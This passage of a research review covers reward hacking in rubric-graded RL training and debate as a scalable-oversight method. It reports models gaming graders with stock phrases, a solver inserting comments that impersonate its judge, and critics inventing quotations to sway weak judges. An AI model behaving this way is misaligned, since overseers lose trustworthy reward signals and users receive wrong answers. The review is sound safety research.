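The win rate rose from 10.6% with the best of the coverage rewards to 68.0% with FORK, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. FORK beat the original model mainly because its answers were more complete and safer. It repaired most of the harm that a coverage reward does to accuracy, but only brought factual correctness back to about the original model's level.

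A simpler approach added two generic criteria, one of which required every claim to be correct and supported, but factual correctness was no better than with coverage alone. This is probably because the criterion gives one yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. Most long answers contain at least one error, so most answers in a batch would fail, and correcting one error out of several would not raise the score. FORK rewards each correction separately. Increasing the weights of the criteria that penalise faults didn't help much either, with a win rate of 8.5%.

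However, the grader may not need to score each sentence separately. The researchers also tried rewarding the model based on the grader's overall preference between its answer and the original model's. The grader was told to consider coverage, necessity and correctness. This produced a win rate of 65.4%, although the answers covered less of the rubric (27.5%).

The exact win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In the main comparison, which used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge was instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. With different instructions, FORK's win rate was 84.8%, and the win rate of a variant with other precision criteria rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK kept its advantage over the original model under both sets of instructions, but the ranking of the variants changed.

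FORK also relies on an AI grader's truth ratings. On a sample of 40 answers, the training grader's judgements of factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models. The method barely changes the wording of each sentence, so confident phrasing can still influence the grader.

### Varying the criteria, improving them, or stopping early

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric as written but removed a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all answers in a batch on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time, so using one should be less rewarding than writing an answer that is good in many ways.

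The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and checked the results by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply the full rubrics of two other datasets. Without dropout, the medical score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model.

| | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
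|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, and mostly slowed the later decline without stopping it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Removing similar criteria together worked somewhat better, because otherwise a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same trick. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the average medical score below the level without dropout, as did giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

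Dropout and FORK address different problems, and a developer could combine them. Dropout makes it harder to exploit a grader's errors on the listed criteria, but it can't penalise a false statement that no criterion covers. FORK checks every sentence but depends on the grader's judgement. Ryu and colleagues did not include dropout in their comparison, and the two studies used different models and measures, so the two methods' gains aren't comparable.

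Since the peaks were so similar, stopping at the right time might achieve much of what dropout does. It's hard to know when to stop, though, because the training grader's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In their four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the panel also used the rubric, so the test can't detect errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

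Developers can also improve the criteria before training. *Chasing the Tail* argues that reward errors do the most harm among the highest-scoring answers. Its method has a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that distinguish them. In health, rubrics refined on several varied pairs raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, so some of that gain may reflect its own preferences. However, the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs faulty criteria before training, and presents this as a complement to dropout.

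## Rewarding the more convincing side in a debate

In the training experiments described so far, no model had to answer an opponent. The strongest case for deliberately rewarding persuasiveness depends on adding an opponent. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the one that convinces the judge gets the reward. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

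### Why an opponent should help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides who won. Their argument that this would make models honest comes down to five premises:

1. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
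2. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose any flaw it finds.
3. The debate can narrow the disagreement down to a point that the judge is able to settle.
4. The debaters can't fake the evidence they show the judge.
5. Training brings both debaters close to their best possible play.

Suppose one debater confidently claims that the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. Its opponent can show the judge an atlas that marks Port Vila as the capital, which lets the judge settle the question even without having heard of either town.

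When a model argues alone, nobody has a reason to expose its lies, so it doesn't matter how easy they would be to refute. Irving and colleagues describe the difference in terms of computational complexity. Let q be the question and let H be the judge, who returns 1 to accept an answer:

- One model: the answer wins if there is an argument x for which H(q, x) = 1.
- Two models: the answer wins if there is an argument x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever reply y the opponent makes.

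A polished falsehood meets the first condition if the judge can't see what is wrong with it. It meets the second only if the judge still can't see the flaw after hearing the best available reply.

In a small demonstration, a program had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a wrong digit at the start.

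Later theoretical work found a weakness in the first premise. A dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this "obfuscated arguments problem" as a major obstacle for the theory.

### Debates about a hidden passage

The best-known evidence for debate comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

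The researchers compared debate with consultancy, a baseline introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Consultants could also use verified quotations, and both arrangements had the same total word limit.

| Judges' accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
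|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n selection, in which another model picked the arguments most likely to persuade the judge. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In debate, the selection helped the side with the correct answer more, whereas in consultancy it helped more when the assigned answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so consultants had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The evidence that human judges also benefit from more persuasive debaters is more limited. They were less accurate with two weaker debaters, but those debates used different questions.

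Persuasive consultants may do harm partly because the judge is gullible. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael says the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are wrong, such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained its debaters against copies of themselves. According to Michael, debate was the only setup in which stronger models significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

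Khan and colleagues also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. A consultant could quote real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. In a debate, the opponent could supply the missing sentences. Debates failed most often, in 67% of cases, because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

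In a separate test with an AI judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and rose above the usual level when they could quote but not argue. Letting them argue in their own words therefore helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Earlier experiments on QuALITY had been discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and others found that one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The study that introduced consultancy found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

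Debate also has an advantage when the judge can't see the passage, because the debaters can help just by finding the right sentences. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage by using programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

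The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. In those three, the false positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than in consultancy, and judges rejected about as many correct answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked much less themselves when a critic was present, and treated its objections as evidence rather than as claims to verify. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

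In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged arguments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Going by the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 judges and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Results varied widely among AI judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

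More persuasive debaters don't always make judges more accurate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on questions from TruthfulQA. More capable judges were more accurate, but the debaters' strength made no difference.

### Training models to win

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. Their model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each final answer was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and eventually almost all its answers contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the answer key.

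The critic did not become honest. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to limit their length. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, wrote in capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy back almost to the level reached with the normal judge. In another experiment, critics trained on correct labels learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

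These results suggest that the criticism helps more than the reward for being persuasive. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this with best-of-n selection instead of training. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selection was fairly mild. Under full training, a model might learn to get around a critic that never changes. Kenton and colleagues report that fixed critics were no better than no critic in preliminary experiments, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver.

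### How a false answer can win a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how misleading rhetoric from one side affects verdicts. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side relied on jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case meant to have a lasting influence. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

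The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Only one side in each debate used the techniques. If both sides learned them in training, the effects might cancel out, but the researchers didn't test this.

Some debate setups put the truthful side at a disadvantage. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model defends a false answer forcefully and without expressing doubt, while the other explains the correct answer without using persuasive techniques. A win for the false answer wouldn't contradict Irving and colleagues, because the truthful side isn't arguing to win. But the setup is realistic for a rater comparing a confident error with a cautious correct answer.

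The advantage measured for true answers may actually be an advantage for answers the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, and the researchers had to adjust the debaters' instructions to reduce this. If persuasiveness depends on belief, debate could favour a false answer that both debaters believe. Such mistaken beliefs are common in preference data, where models usually aren't trying to deceive anyone.

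### What a rater would need

An ordinary rating task is more like consultancy than debate, a comparison that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes for anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. The ordinary task is less hazardous than Khan and colleagues' version of consultancy in one way, because nobody assigns the model a wrong answer half the time. But Elasky and colleagues' consultants also defended their own answers, and this made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong ones.

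Raters who don't know the answer can't rely on truth being more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

The debate experiments therefore don't justify adding a convincingness item to an ordinary rubric, nor did they test one. Khan and colleagues' judges were trying to choose the correct answer, and the researchers measured persuasiveness by how often a debater's side won. The judges' choices are closer to truth ratings made with help than to scores for how convincing an answer seems.

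Raters who compare two answers side by side see a rival answer but no rebuttal. When Kenton and colleagues showed their AI judge two solutions at a time, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it submitted one. Quotations can't replace an opponent, since Khan and colleagues' consultants, who argued unopposed, had them too. The same limit applies to WebGPT and GopherCite, which also chose their own quotations.

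For the debate results to carry over, raters would need a rival answer, a rebuttal from someone able to find the flaws, and quotations that a person or program has matched to a trustworthy source. They would also need time to check the rebuttal, and a rubric that has them judge which answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one short independent critique per answer may be enough when the critic is better than the rater at spotting errors. If the rater can't check the critique, the first model should be able to reply, because a critic can also win by bluffing.

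In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together rather than compete, reducing a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average without rewarding either side for being more convincing.
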